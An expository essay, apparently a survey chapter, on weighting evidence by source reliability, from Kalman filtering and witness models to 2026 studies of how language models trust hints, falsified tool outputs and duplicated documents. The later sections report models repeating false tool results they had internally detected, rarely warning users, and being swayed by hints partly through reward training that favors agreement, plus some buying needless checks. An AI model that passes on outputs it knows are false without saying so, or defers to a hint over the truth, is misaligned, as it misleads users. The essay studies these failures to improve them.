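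A limit on an error's influence can still be too loose. *Performance Bounds and Robust Filtering for LEO Inter-Satellite Synchronization* (2026) describes satellites that synchronize their clocks by exchanging signals. A Huber-type weight reduced the effect of a 300-standard-deviation error to that of an error of about 21 standard deviations, which still dominated the update. The method therefore rejects extreme errors and applies the Huber weight to the rest. In a simulated atmosphere where about one value in a thousand was corrupt, Duran-Martin and colleagues found that clipping errors at a threshold could work as well as ignoring errors beyond it, but the accuracy of clipping depended more on the threshold they chose.

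Heavy-tailed distributions don't automatically limit an outlier's effect on the estimate, either. The filter by Roth and colleagues uses Student's t distributions throughout, but it still moves the estimate in proportion to the error, and its stated uncertainty grows with the error. With the poor thermometer's numbers and a typical tail setting, a reading of 260 would move the estimate to 80 and multiply the squared uncertainty by about 900. The method in *Robust and Trend Following Student's t Kalman Smoothers* (2013) uses heavy tails only for the measurement noise, so an outlier has little effect on the estimate.

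Where a filter puts the heavy tails determines whether it attributes a surprising reading to the sensor or to a change in the world. A second version of the filter in the same 2013 work puts them on changes in the world, so that the estimate can follow a sudden jump. Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, allow for both explanations by clipping the pull toward the reading and the pull back toward the prior. But a single reading isn't enough to determine whether the thermometer broke or the room caught fire. Statisticians have studied this problem since at least 1973. According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Dawid gave conditions that year under which the updated belief approaches the prior as an observation becomes more extreme. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the proofs since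 then and conclude that they fall far short of covering models as complex as those in everyday use.

The source's reliability, r, limits the evidence weight of a yes-or-no report. If r = 0.99, the weight is log 99, or 4.6, however implausible the claim, so a prior belief of one in a million rises to only about one in ten thousand. But an implausible claim can also be evidence that the source is unreliable. A page that lists a departure at 27:00 probably has other errors too, yet if r is fixed, the page's other claims keep the same weight.

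### A constant slant

R, the expected squared error of a source's reports, mixes two things:

expected squared error = variance of the scatter + slant²

A thermometer that reads six degrees too high on average, with a variance of 4/3, has an expected squared error of 37.3. So does an unbiased thermometer with a variance of 37.3. The two are equally good for a single reading, and R describes both correctly. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the variance but not the bias, so the expected squared error falls to 0.37 for the unbiased thermometer but only to about 36 for the biased one.

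If someone has measured the slant, the filter can subtract it. Yang and Boyd mention that their filter extends easily to noise whose average isn't zero. If nobody knows the slant, the filter can treat it as another uncertain quantity. If thermometers of this make have slants with variance B, the average of n readings from one of them has an error variance of B + R/n, where R is now the variance of the scatter alone. The precision of that average can never exceed 1/B. With B = 36 and a prior variance of 4, the total gain can't exceed 0.1, however many readings the filter takes. To do better, the filter needs a reference such as melting ice, or other thermometers whose slants differ.

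A single accuracy figure is misleading when a source is slanted toward one answer. Suppose an airline's app shows "on time" for 98% of the flights that leave on time and 60% of those that leave late. If 80% of flights are punctual, the app is right 86% of the time. When the app shows "on time", a model that put r = 0.86 into the formula would raise its belief that the flight is on time from 0.8 to 0.96. The correct figure is 0.87, because the app also shows "on time" for most late flights. When the app shows a delay, the model would raise its belief in a delay from 0.2 to only 0.61. The correct figure is 0.83, because the app almost never shows a delay for a punctual flight.

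Keeping a separate rate for each answer fixes this. The evidence weight of "on time" is then log(0.98/0.6), or 0.5, and the weight of "delayed" is log(0.4/0.02), or 3.0. People apply this rule informally when they trust a seller's admission of a defect more than the seller's praise.

### Copied documents

If three independent sources with r = 0.8 agree that a yes-or-no claim is true, each multiplies the claim's odds by 4. Together they multiply the odds by 64, which raises an even belief to 0.985. If two of the three copied the third, the odds should be multiplied by 4 only once, which gives a belief of 0.8. A model that treats copies as independent makes an error that grows quickly with their number, and ten copies would take even odds to about a million to one.

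Even partial copying makes a second source much less informative. Suppose that half the time the second source copies the first, and otherwise it checks the claim itself. Agreement between the two then multiplies the odds by 6, compared with 16 for independent sources, and the belief reaches 0.86 instead of 0.94. Measured in log-odds, the second source adds less than a third of the evidence it would add if it were independent. This can happen without bad intent, though people who coordinate false pages produce the same pattern on purpose.

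Engineers met this problem when they began to connect sensors in networks. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of cars, roadside stations and cloud services that exchange estimates of where other vehicles and pedestrians are. The estimates pass through so many systems that nobody can keep track of which sensor supplied which data. If a car combines two estimates with the ordinary formula, it may count the same measurement twice and calculate a variance that is too small.

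Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a remedy in 1997, which they named covariance intersection. The ordinary rule adds the two precisions. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them:

new precision = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the filter sets to make the result as precise as possible. The new estimate is an average of the two, weighted using ω and the variances. If neither stated variance is too small, the new variance will not be too small either, whatever the correlation between the errors.

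For a single quantity, this guarantee means discarding one of the estimates. The combined precision is a weighted average of the two precisions, so it is highest when ω keeps only the more precise estimate. The method is more useful for several quantities at once. Suppose one estimate of a ship's position has a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. The ordinary rule gives 0.9, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter guaranteed bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, a better method may exist.

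The obvious counterpart for claims is to average the evidence weights of agreeing sources instead of adding them. Three sources with r = 0.8 then give a belief of 0.8, as if they were copies. The strict guarantee doesn't carry over, because two sources could be right together less often than independent ones when the claim is true, and wrong together whenever either is wrong when it is false. If both have r = 0.8, their agreement could then justify a belief of only 0.75, less than either source alone would justify. This combination of errors seems unlikely in practice. The usual problem with averaging is that it discards real corroboration, since three reporters who each called the airline do justify 0.985. Distinguishing the reporters from the copies requires information about where each text came from.

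### Reports about different things

Before a model weighs two reports against each other, it needs to check whether they concern the same thing. Two pages can disagree about a flight and both be right if one describes Monday's flight and the other Tuesday's.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, studied how people handle this question with sights and sounds. Nineteen people saw a brief flash, heard a brief tone, or got both at once. Each came from one of five positions from left to right, and people reported where the flash and the tone had been. Vision pulls the apparent position of a sound toward what is seen, an effect that ventriloquists use. In the experiment, this pull was weaker when the flash and the tone were farther apart.

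The researchers explained the results with a model in which either one event caused both signals or two separate events did. The model computes the probability of each case from the distance between the signals and the prior probability that they share a cause. It then computes the best estimate for each case and averages the two, weighted by those probabilities. With four adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always combines the signals. The fitted prior probability of a common cause was only 0.28, so people were far from assuming that a flash and a tone belong together. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reviews later experiments that found the same gradual change from combining signals to separating them in both people and other primates.

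The same calculation works for the poor thermometer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it hangs in the right room, and otherwise it hangs in another room, where its readings vary around 20 with a variance of 100. If it is in the right room, the prediction error has a variance of 16. A reading of 26 is about equally likely in either room, so the probability that it is the right room stays near 0.8 and the estimate moves to 21.2. A reading of 32 reduces that probability to 0.19, and the estimate moves only to 20.6. A reading of 40 has practically no effect. The heavy-tailed filters behave similarly, but here the thermometer may be working perfectly.

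Let s be the probability that a report is about the question at hand. If reports about something else are equally likely to name any of the K answers, a report's effective accuracy for this question is sr + (1 − s)/K. On a four-option question, a page with r = 0.9 and an even chance of describing the right flight has an effective accuracy of 0.575, so its evidence weight drops from 3.3 to 1.4.

People in the experiment had little besides distance to judge by. Text usually offers better clues, such as a date, an airline or a route, and a model can check these before it compares departure times. Skipping the check also makes the estimate of r less accurate. A model that scores Monday's page against Tuesday's departures will record errors that weren't on the page, and will then give the page too little weight on Mondays.

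### A witness of unknown reliability

Everything so far treats r as given, but the assistant often knows little about a source except its latest claim. That claim is itself evidence about the source. If a stranger insists that the moon landings never happened, most listeners lower their opinion of the stranger more than they change their view of the landings.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann made this exact in 2003. Merdes and colleagues set out their model and compare it with its main rival. A witness is either fully reliable, and always reports the truth, or a randomizer, who confirms a claim with probability a whether or not it is true. Let h be the prior belief in the claim and t the prior probability that the witness is reliable. When the witness confirms the claim, Bayes' rule gives

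new belief in the claim = h(t + (1 − t)a) / (ht + (1 − t)a)

new belief that the witness is reliable = ht / (ht + (1 − t)a)

With t = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the results are:

| Prior belief in the claim | New belief in the claim | New belief that the witness is reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The odds of the claim rise by a factor of 4 in every row, as they would for a source with r = 0.8. The content of the report changes the witness's estimated reliability, which rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is less. This affects how much weight the witness's next claim gets. On an unrelated yes-or-no question, the witness in the last row now counts as a source with r = 0.62. The model thus makes the adjustment that the fixed formula lacked for the page with the 27:00 departure. Merdes and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary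 people revised their beliefs in roughly this way.

Agreement between independent witnesses can restore their credibility, and the effect is strongest for odd claims. Bovens and Hartmann discuss this in their chapter *Testimony* (2003) as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose a flight leaves from one of n gates, all equally likely. Each witness is reliable with probability t = 0.6, and an unreliable witness is a randomizer who names any gate with equal probability. One witness who names a particular gate justifies a belief of 0.64 if there are ten gates and 0.60 if there are a hundred. Two who name the same gate justify 0.97 and 0.996. The claim becomes more credible with a hundred gates, despite being less plausible at first, because two randomizers would hardly ever pick the same gate. In the ten-gate case, the belief that each witness is reliable rises from 0.6 to 0.91. These results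 depend on independence, because a second witness who copied the first would have agreed whether or not the first was right.

The model handles repetition badly for the same reason. If one witness confirms a yes-or-no claim three times, the belief climbs from 0.5 to 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93, because the model assumes that an unreliable witness answers by a new coin toss each time and would probably have contradicted itself. But a user who types the same claim three times isn't choosing at random each time. The model is just as unrealistic when a witness contradicts an earlier report. Merdes and colleagues note that even one contradiction means the witness can't be fully reliable in this model, so the belief in the claim returns to its starting value.

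Erik Olsson's rival 2011 model avoids that rigidity by keeping a probability distribution over every level of accuracy a source could have, from always right to always wrong. Each report changes the belief in the claim according to the average of that distribution, then changes the distribution according to how well the report fitted the belief. This allows for honest sources that sometimes err, but the model can fail in a way that Bovens and Hartmann's doesn't.

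Suppose a listener's belief in a claim is 0.1, and the listener expects a source to be right 60% of the time but is quite uncertain about that figure (a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2). When the source confirms the claim, the belief rises to 0.14 and the expected accuracy falls to 0.52. A second confirmation raises the belief to 0.15 and lowers the expected accuracy to 0.47. Because that is below one half, the listener now treats whatever the source reports as less likely to be true, and a third confirmation lowers the belief to 0.14. If the claim was true and the source perfectly accurate, the listener has come to distrust the source because of its correct reports.

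Part of the trouble is that Olsson's model, as researchers usually apply it, processes reports one at a time without tracking how they are connected. After the first report, the claim and the source's accuracy are no longer independent, because if the claim is true, the source is probably good. Merdes and colleagues explain that a correct calculation keeps this link by treating all the reports together. Processing them one at a time loses the link, so the final belief can depend on the order in which the reports arrived. They add that real listeners can hardly avoid processing reports this way, since they don't know in advance what a source will report later.

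Merdes and colleagues conclude from their simulations that neither model solves the basic problem of learning whom to trust from testimony alone. Both estimate a source's reliability from how well it agrees with beliefs that may be wrong. The alternative is to check the source against outcomes. Doctors can do this with a pregnancy test because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant. Claims about departure times can also be checked, since airports record when each flight left. But nobody ever records the answer for a large share of the claims that an AI model reads.

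## How current language models weigh tools, documents and users

The weight a language model gives a web page is a by-product of training, not the result of calculating a source accuracy r. Researchers have to infer this weight from behavior, usually by comparing a model's answers with and without the source's report. Several 2026 studies did this, and their results seem at first to conflict. In some, models repeated false tool outputs even on questions they could answer correctly by themselves, while in another, one model handled unreliable partners almost perfectly.

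### How far a report moves an answer

Guo and colleagues gave three small models multiple-choice exam questions with a hint, such as a sentence saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. Other versions attributed the hint to the user's friend or dog. The researchers chose the suggested answer without regard to whether it was right. For each of 800 pairs of question and suggested answer, they sampled 200 to 500 responses with each hint and as many without one, then calculated how much the hint changed the log-odds of the suggested answer.

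On average, the shift toward the hinted answer hardly depended on how likely the model was to choose that answer without the hint, at least for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. A professor's hint added about 3.9 to the answer's log-odds in Qwen 3.5 and 3.4 in Gemma 4, while a dog's hint added 2.4 and 2.1. The relative probabilities of the other three answers stayed nearly the same. Both patterns follow from Bayes' rule if the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, so the models' responses had roughly the right form. The size of the shifts is harder to justify, because a shift of 2.4 raises a probability of 0.25 to 0.79, which would be correct if the dog answered 79% of exam questions correctly.

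The effect of a hint varied a lot between questions, and most of that variation had little to do with the source. On questions where the dog's hint had an unusually large effect, the friend's hint usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a departure from Bayes' rule in the form of the response as well. They compare a suggested answer with an alternative and describe the model's final log-odds between the two as

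final log-odds = b × prior log-odds + evidence weight

Under Bayes' rule, b, the exponent on a model's prior odds, is 1. In arithmetic problems, b was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured, so a report reduced the influence of the prior odds. Suppose a model's odds are 99 to 1 for 127 over 137 as the value of 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator then returns 137. If this report multiplies the odds of 137 by 20, the model's odds should still favor 127 by about 5 to 1. With b = 0.4, the prior odds shrink to about 6 to 1, and the same report puts 137 ahead by about 3 to 1. In Kalman filter terms, the model updates as if its prior variance P were larger than it is. The exponent b was lower when the number came from a tool than when a user stated it.

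The models tested by Guo and colleagues had a b between 0.9 and 1.1. Those models reasoned at length before answering, while Kawada and Kellis read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The tasks also differed, and either difference could explain the gap.

Across twelve models and eight subjects, Kawada and Kellis also found that a wrong answer is more persuasive if the model was already inclined to give it. A source that makes the same mistakes as the model therefore does more harm than one that makes just as many mistakes at random. Measuring the source's accuracy alone would not reveal this. The same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model has more correct answers that the evidence could overturn.

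### Telling the model how reliable a source is

The hints from professors and dogs left the models to guess at the source's accuracy. In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues stated it. They told Qwen and Gemma that a predictor was right in a given percentage of cases and otherwise chose evenly among the three wrong options, which is exactly the situation in which the evidence weight is log(3r/(1 − r)). The table compares this value with the average shift in each model:

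| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen gave about the right weight to the most accurate predictor in the table, but it gave two thirds as much weight to one that guesses at random. Both models also moved toward the answers of a predictor that is always wrong, by 2.0 in Qwen and 1.7 in Gemma.

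The models could move away from an answer when told it was wrong. When a professor said the answer was not C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer from a source's low accuracy that its suggestion was evidence against the suggested answer.

Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model reduced the average shift to 0.44 in both models but did not eliminate it. In some of the written reasoning, the model treated the sentence as an instruction to choose the malicious actor's answer rather than as evidence about which answer was correct.

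Warnings had a similar partial effect. The researchers placed the professor's and dog's hints in a mock retrieved document and added a sentence telling the model not to rely on it. The warning reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, but shifts of 1.0 to 2.1 remained.

All of these models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the best current models are far larger. But *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that stated reliability also had little effect on larger models. The researchers falsified search results, attached a reliability label to each and instructed six models to consider the labels. The models repeated the false answer in 73.7% of runs when the label was 0.95 and in 71.5% when it was 0.10. The labels "High" and "Low" made slightly more difference, at 74.9% and 70.3%. The figure was 75.4% without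 any label.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use a source's stated reliability both when they first read a claim and when later evidence contradicts it. The prompt included a source's figure for the probability that a coin lands heads, along with how often the source's past reports had been accurate, either 95% or 55% of the time. The model then saw the results of sixteen tosses. A reader who assumes that an inaccurate report carries no information should give the less reliable source's figure less weight from the start and abandon it sooner if the tosses contradict it.

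Of the six models in this test, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable source and dropped its claim faster. When the claimed probability rose by ten points, the model's estimate rose by 9.9 points for the reliable source and 8.2 for the unreliable one. After sixteen tosses, it retained 83% of the effect of the reliable claim and 45% of the effect of the unreliable one. It still discounted the unreliable source too little at the start, since the ideal reader's estimate would rise by only 5.5 points. Gemma-3-12B only discounted the unreliable source, Qwen3-8B only dropped its claim faster, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. In the three smallest models, the pattern changed when the researchers reworded the question.

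### A possible cause in training

Guo and colleagues propose that reward training could produce a shift that depends so little on the source. This training rewards a model for certain responses and penalizes it for departing from the original model. Suppose the model gets a reward R whenever it picks the suggested answer, and the penalty has weight β. The optimal model then adds R/β to the log-odds of the suggested answer on every question and leaves the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged.

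That result compares the trained model with the original one, whereas the experiments compare the trained model's answers with and without a hint. To connect them, the researchers split the measured shift into three parts:

shift = A + B − C

A is the original model's response to the hint. B is what training adds to the log-odds of the suggested answer when the hint is present, and equals R/β in the ideal case. C is how much training changes that answer's log-odds when there is no hint, a side effect that occurs because the same parameters produce both kinds of response.

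The researchers tested the idea on a very small transformer with artificial four-option questions. One source of hints carried no information, and the other was right about 47.5% of the time, which justifies a shift of 1. They first trained the model to respond correctly to both sources, then rewarded it equally for following either. After this, the useless source also produced a substantial positive shift, though the informative source still produced a larger one. Both shifts were roughly constant across prior probabilities, as in the language models.

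A reward of this kind would explain why a large part of the shift in the table above is the same whatever the stated accuracy. Real training plausibly contains such a reward, since Guo and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human ratings used in training can favor agreement with the user over truth. But they had no access to the training of the language models they tested, so they could not measure A, B and C for those models. They also chose which stage of the small model's training to analyze partly because its curves resembled those of the language models, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

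### Kinds of source and repeated text

Models distinguish between kinds of source when two documents conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They compared each model's answers with and without named sources for the tables, for example a government agency for one and a social media user for the other. The facts and sources were fictional, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge of them.

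The models' preferences were fairly consistent. They generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually gave answers that matched these preferences. But the answers significantly contradicted the preferences in 38 of 195 comparisons, so they do not reliably predict which source a model will follow.

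All 13 models preferred a government agency to a social media user, but reversed that preference when the user's table appeared twice under the same username. The average change in preference was 30 percentage points. The change was 34 points when the two copies came from different users, but only 6 points when a single table named both users at its head.

The models thus responded strongly to duplicated text and only slightly to a second independent source, which is nearly the reverse of what the evidence justifies. This is the same double counting that occurs with copied documents, except that here the copying is visible.

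Telling models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer with a repeated table as it had originally answered without the repetition. In a comparison between a government source and no source, this training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and preserved 72.5% of the original preference.

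The experiment used older open-weight models, made them choose an answer without reasoning first, and gave them equally plausible claims. The source may matter less when one claim is absurd.

### False tool outputs

Yang and colleagues tested a setting closer to deployed use, in which a model calls a tool, reads the result and answers a user. They gave 14 models a web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarizes documents), then falsified what these tools returned. In the main condition, the falsehoods were plausible. A search for the German chancellor returned Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A summary of the paper that introduced the transformer said the design relies on convolution, an older technique, instead of attention. The code tool returned a number that was 1% to 100% too large, or too small by a similar factor, and had the wrong sign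 half the time.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content appeared in the final answer, among runs where the model had received it. The override rate is the same share for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts:

| | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
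| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The models differed most on code. Four OpenAI models answered 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems correctly on their own but replaced about half of those correct answers with the tool's wrong ones. Muse Glimmer did so in fewer than 5% of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in about 7%. Most of the 14 models were small or medium-sized, so the researchers also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These four adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates between 33% and 40%.

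A high adoption rate can be reasonable, because a model that doesn't know who the chancellor is should believe a search engine that is usually right. The override rate excludes most such cases, but it can still include reasonable decisions. In one example, all 14 models knew without a tool that the first animal to orbit the Earth was the dog Laika, and several switched when the tool named Albert II, a monkey who flew earlier but never reached orbit. Suppose a model gives Laika a probability of 0.9 and Albert II 0.01, and the search engine is right 95% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong animals, its report multiplies the odds of Albert II against Laika by 190, and the model should switch. If half of its errors name Albert II because people confuse the two flights, the report multiplies them by only 38, and the model should stay with Laika.

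Adopting the less plausible falsehoods is harder to excuse. When the false search result was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models still adopted it in 12.6% of runs. When the code tool's output was wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, they adopted it in 24.5%. The drop from 68.0% to 12.6% for search shows that the models partly filter out surprising reports, as the gate does in a Kalman filter.

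More realistic tasks gave mixed results. The override rate was 91.9% when a sub-agent gave a false report on a long document that the model had to answer questions about, and 21.4% on arithmetic word problems. In tasks that required a model to look up a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy fell from over 98% with correct tools to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results.

Models that work with images have a similar weakness. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model photographs with text presented as the output of an object detector. When the text correctly reported an object, the model gave a probability of 0.99 that the object was visible. When the text indicated that the detector had found no such object, the probability fell to 0.14, although the object was in plain view. A prompt to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the image raised it only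 to 0.46.

Yang and colleagues also gave six models the same false content in other ways, either as information from the user or as a retrieved document under a heading:

| Adoption rate | As a tool return | From the user | As a document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search result | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summary | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The same wrong number was over twenty times as likely to reach the final answer when it came from the code tool as when a user supplied it. Some difference is sensible, because computers make fewer arithmetic errors than people do. The difference also fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models discount their own arithmetic more when a number comes from a tool. But the conditions also differed in whether the model had tools available and how the exchange was structured, so the comparison doesn't isolate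 trust. For search results and summaries, the models treated tools and users almost alike. Weighting by reliability doesn't readily explain why they would distinguish between them only for arithmetic.

### Noticing an error and repeating it

Yang and colleagues found that models often repeat a false result even after detecting a problem. Two Qwen models that show their full reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false code output. In 64% to 73% of those runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

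The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of three models. Using the activity just after the first code output, the probes separated correct outputs from false ones almost perfectly. They scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always ranking a false output as more suspicious than a correct one. The wrong signs may have made some of the false outputs easy to detect, and the result covers only code. Still, the models had the information needed to reject these outputs and often failed to use it.

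Kawada and Kellis reached a similar conclusion by having models judge a suggested answer in one trial and use it in another. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. The researchers could read the result of the check from a Llama model's internal activity, but changing that activity had almost no effect on the answer. Changing the corresponding activity in a Gemma model did change the answer.

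Adding a better estimate of r to a model's input or activity will not improve how the model weighs its sources if the step that produces the answer does not use that estimate.

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the model to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced adoption of false results from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss when the tools were right. Verification could help less in the search test because each question had one fixed false answer, which a second search could return again. Telling the model to compare results with its own knowledge reduced adoption for search further, to 67.6%, but it also reduced accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Lowering the gain on every report limits the harm from false reports but loses some of the benefit of true ones.

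Training had weak effects at the scale tested. The most effective method trained a Qwen model on pairs of responses, rewarding the one that resisted the false search result. Adoption of false results fell from 83.1% to 78.4%, and accuracy when the results were correct fell by 1.7 points. Shifting the models' internal activity along the direction that separated false outputs from correct ones generally reduced adoption but seldom made the answers more accurate.

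### How firmly a model holds a belief

The right gain also depends on how much evidence the current belief rests on. Li and colleagues used a coin of unknown bias to test whether models track this. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give heads a probability of 0.5, but a few more tosses should change the first person's estimate much more. The researchers therefore distinguish what a belief predicts from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. In the room with the poor thermometer, the prior estimate had a weight of three readings.

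One study gave nine language models, with between 8 and 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list of outcomes or as a count of heads and tails. It then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved, which shows how much weight the model gave the first 64. Both versions contain the same evidence and should count as 64 observations. The models treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 observations, depending on the model and the wording of the question, and the count as worth between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

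The errors also went in both directions, so no single correction would fix them. Qwen3-32B gave the summary about five times the weight of the list when asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, but gave the two similar weights when asked about the next toss.

Models did much better when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning, three of the nine wrote down the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total, which gave both the list and the summary a weight of 58 to 67 observations. Of three proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both versions a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% as much weight as the list.

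Li and colleagues suggest that models work out how much evidence supports a belief from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. If so, a travel assistant that replaces its notes on an airline's past delays with a short summary could become much easier or harder to persuade, even though its current estimate stays the same.

### When the rules are part of the question

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested models in 324 scenarios that required working with imperfect partners. The prompt stated how likely each partner was to succeed, how that likelihood might change, and what every action would cost. The model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or do the work another way. Because the prompt gave all the rules, the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point.

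GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios. A common mistake among them was buying checks that weren't worth the price. In one scenario, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later losses by only 0.046. Skipping the check was best in 32 scenarios of this type, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought the check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought it in 26. More than half of the unnecessary checks could not have improved the later decisions.

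The same models could also do too little to learn about a partner. In 15 scenarios, the best first move gave a slightly worse immediate result but revealed how good the partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 chose it once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never chose it.

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the rules and the results so far. This corrected some mistakes and caused others. GPT-6 Luna, for example, fixed four of its six errors but made three new ones. Deciding how to act on a partner's reliability is evidently a separate skill from knowing how reliable the partner is.

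Claude Sonnet 5's results show why these findings are compatible with those on false tool outputs. The model bought nearly every useless check that Chu and Huang offered, yet it accepted about half of the plausible false search results from Yang and colleagues. Chu and Huang ask the model directly about a partner's reliability, supply the numbers and list a check among the available actions. In the search test, the question is about the German chancellor, and nothing suggests that the results might be false. The model has to consider that possibility unprompted, estimate how likely it is and take it into account in its answer.

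The tests by Guo and colleagues fall between these two. Their prompts state the source's reliability but ask about something else, and the model has to connect the reliability to the question. The small models mostly failed. Larger models might succeed, or models might weigh evidence well mainly when the task leads them to write out the calculation, as the coin experiment suggests. None of these studies gave the same models all of these tests, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

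Even GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse when nobody stated the rules. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave it and Claude Opus 5 up to sixteen real experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. A result might concern the same gene in a different type of cancer cell, and the model had to judge how much that revealed about the hypothesis. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three quarters of the time. But their stated probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their average squared error was not significantly lower than if they had always answered 50%. The study also found that models tended to change their probabilities by more than individual results justified.

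Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model with a scoring rule that rewards it most for reporting its true probability, rather than for agreeing with a hint. Training reduced the average squared error to 0.177 in the best version, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. When the researchers left one area of biology out of the training, the model's probabilities in that area were still reasonably calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true.

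## Systems that weight inputs by estimated reliability

The models in the last section had to estimate how reliable their sources were while reading them, and mostly did it badly. Several research groups have instead built the weighting into the system. Some add it to retrieval, where a program scores each source or document before the model answers. Others redesign the network so that each layer computes a precision for the text it processes.

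### A weighted vote among sources

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) selects documents by their relevance to the question, so a false page is about as likely to reach the model as an equally relevant true one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called RA-RAG, which searches each source separately, has the language model answer the question from that source's documents alone, and then takes a weighted vote among the answers.

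The system has no answer key from which to set the weights. It estimates them from how the sources answer a set of fact-checking questions:

1. Every source starts with the same weight.
2. For each question, the system treats the answer with the largest total weight as correct.
3. It scores each source by ŵ, the share of the source's answers that match the winning ones. Questions that a source's documents don't cover are left out.
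4. It changes each source's weight to Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and goes back to step 2 until the weights settle.

The score ŵ estimates a source's accuracy, r. The weight Nŵ − 1 uses N, the number of sources, in place of the number of different answers they could give, so a source as accurate as a random guess gets a weight of zero, and a less accurate one gets a negative weight. For sources not much better than chance, this weight is nearly proportional to the evidence weight from Bayes' rule, log((N − 1)r/(1 − r)), but it is too low for very accurate sources. Among nine sources, one with r = 0.99 gets a weight of 7.9 and two with r = 0.6 get 4.4 each, so the two can outvote the more accurate one. Their evidence weights are 6.7 for the first and 2.5 for each of the others, so the accurate source should win if the errors are independent.

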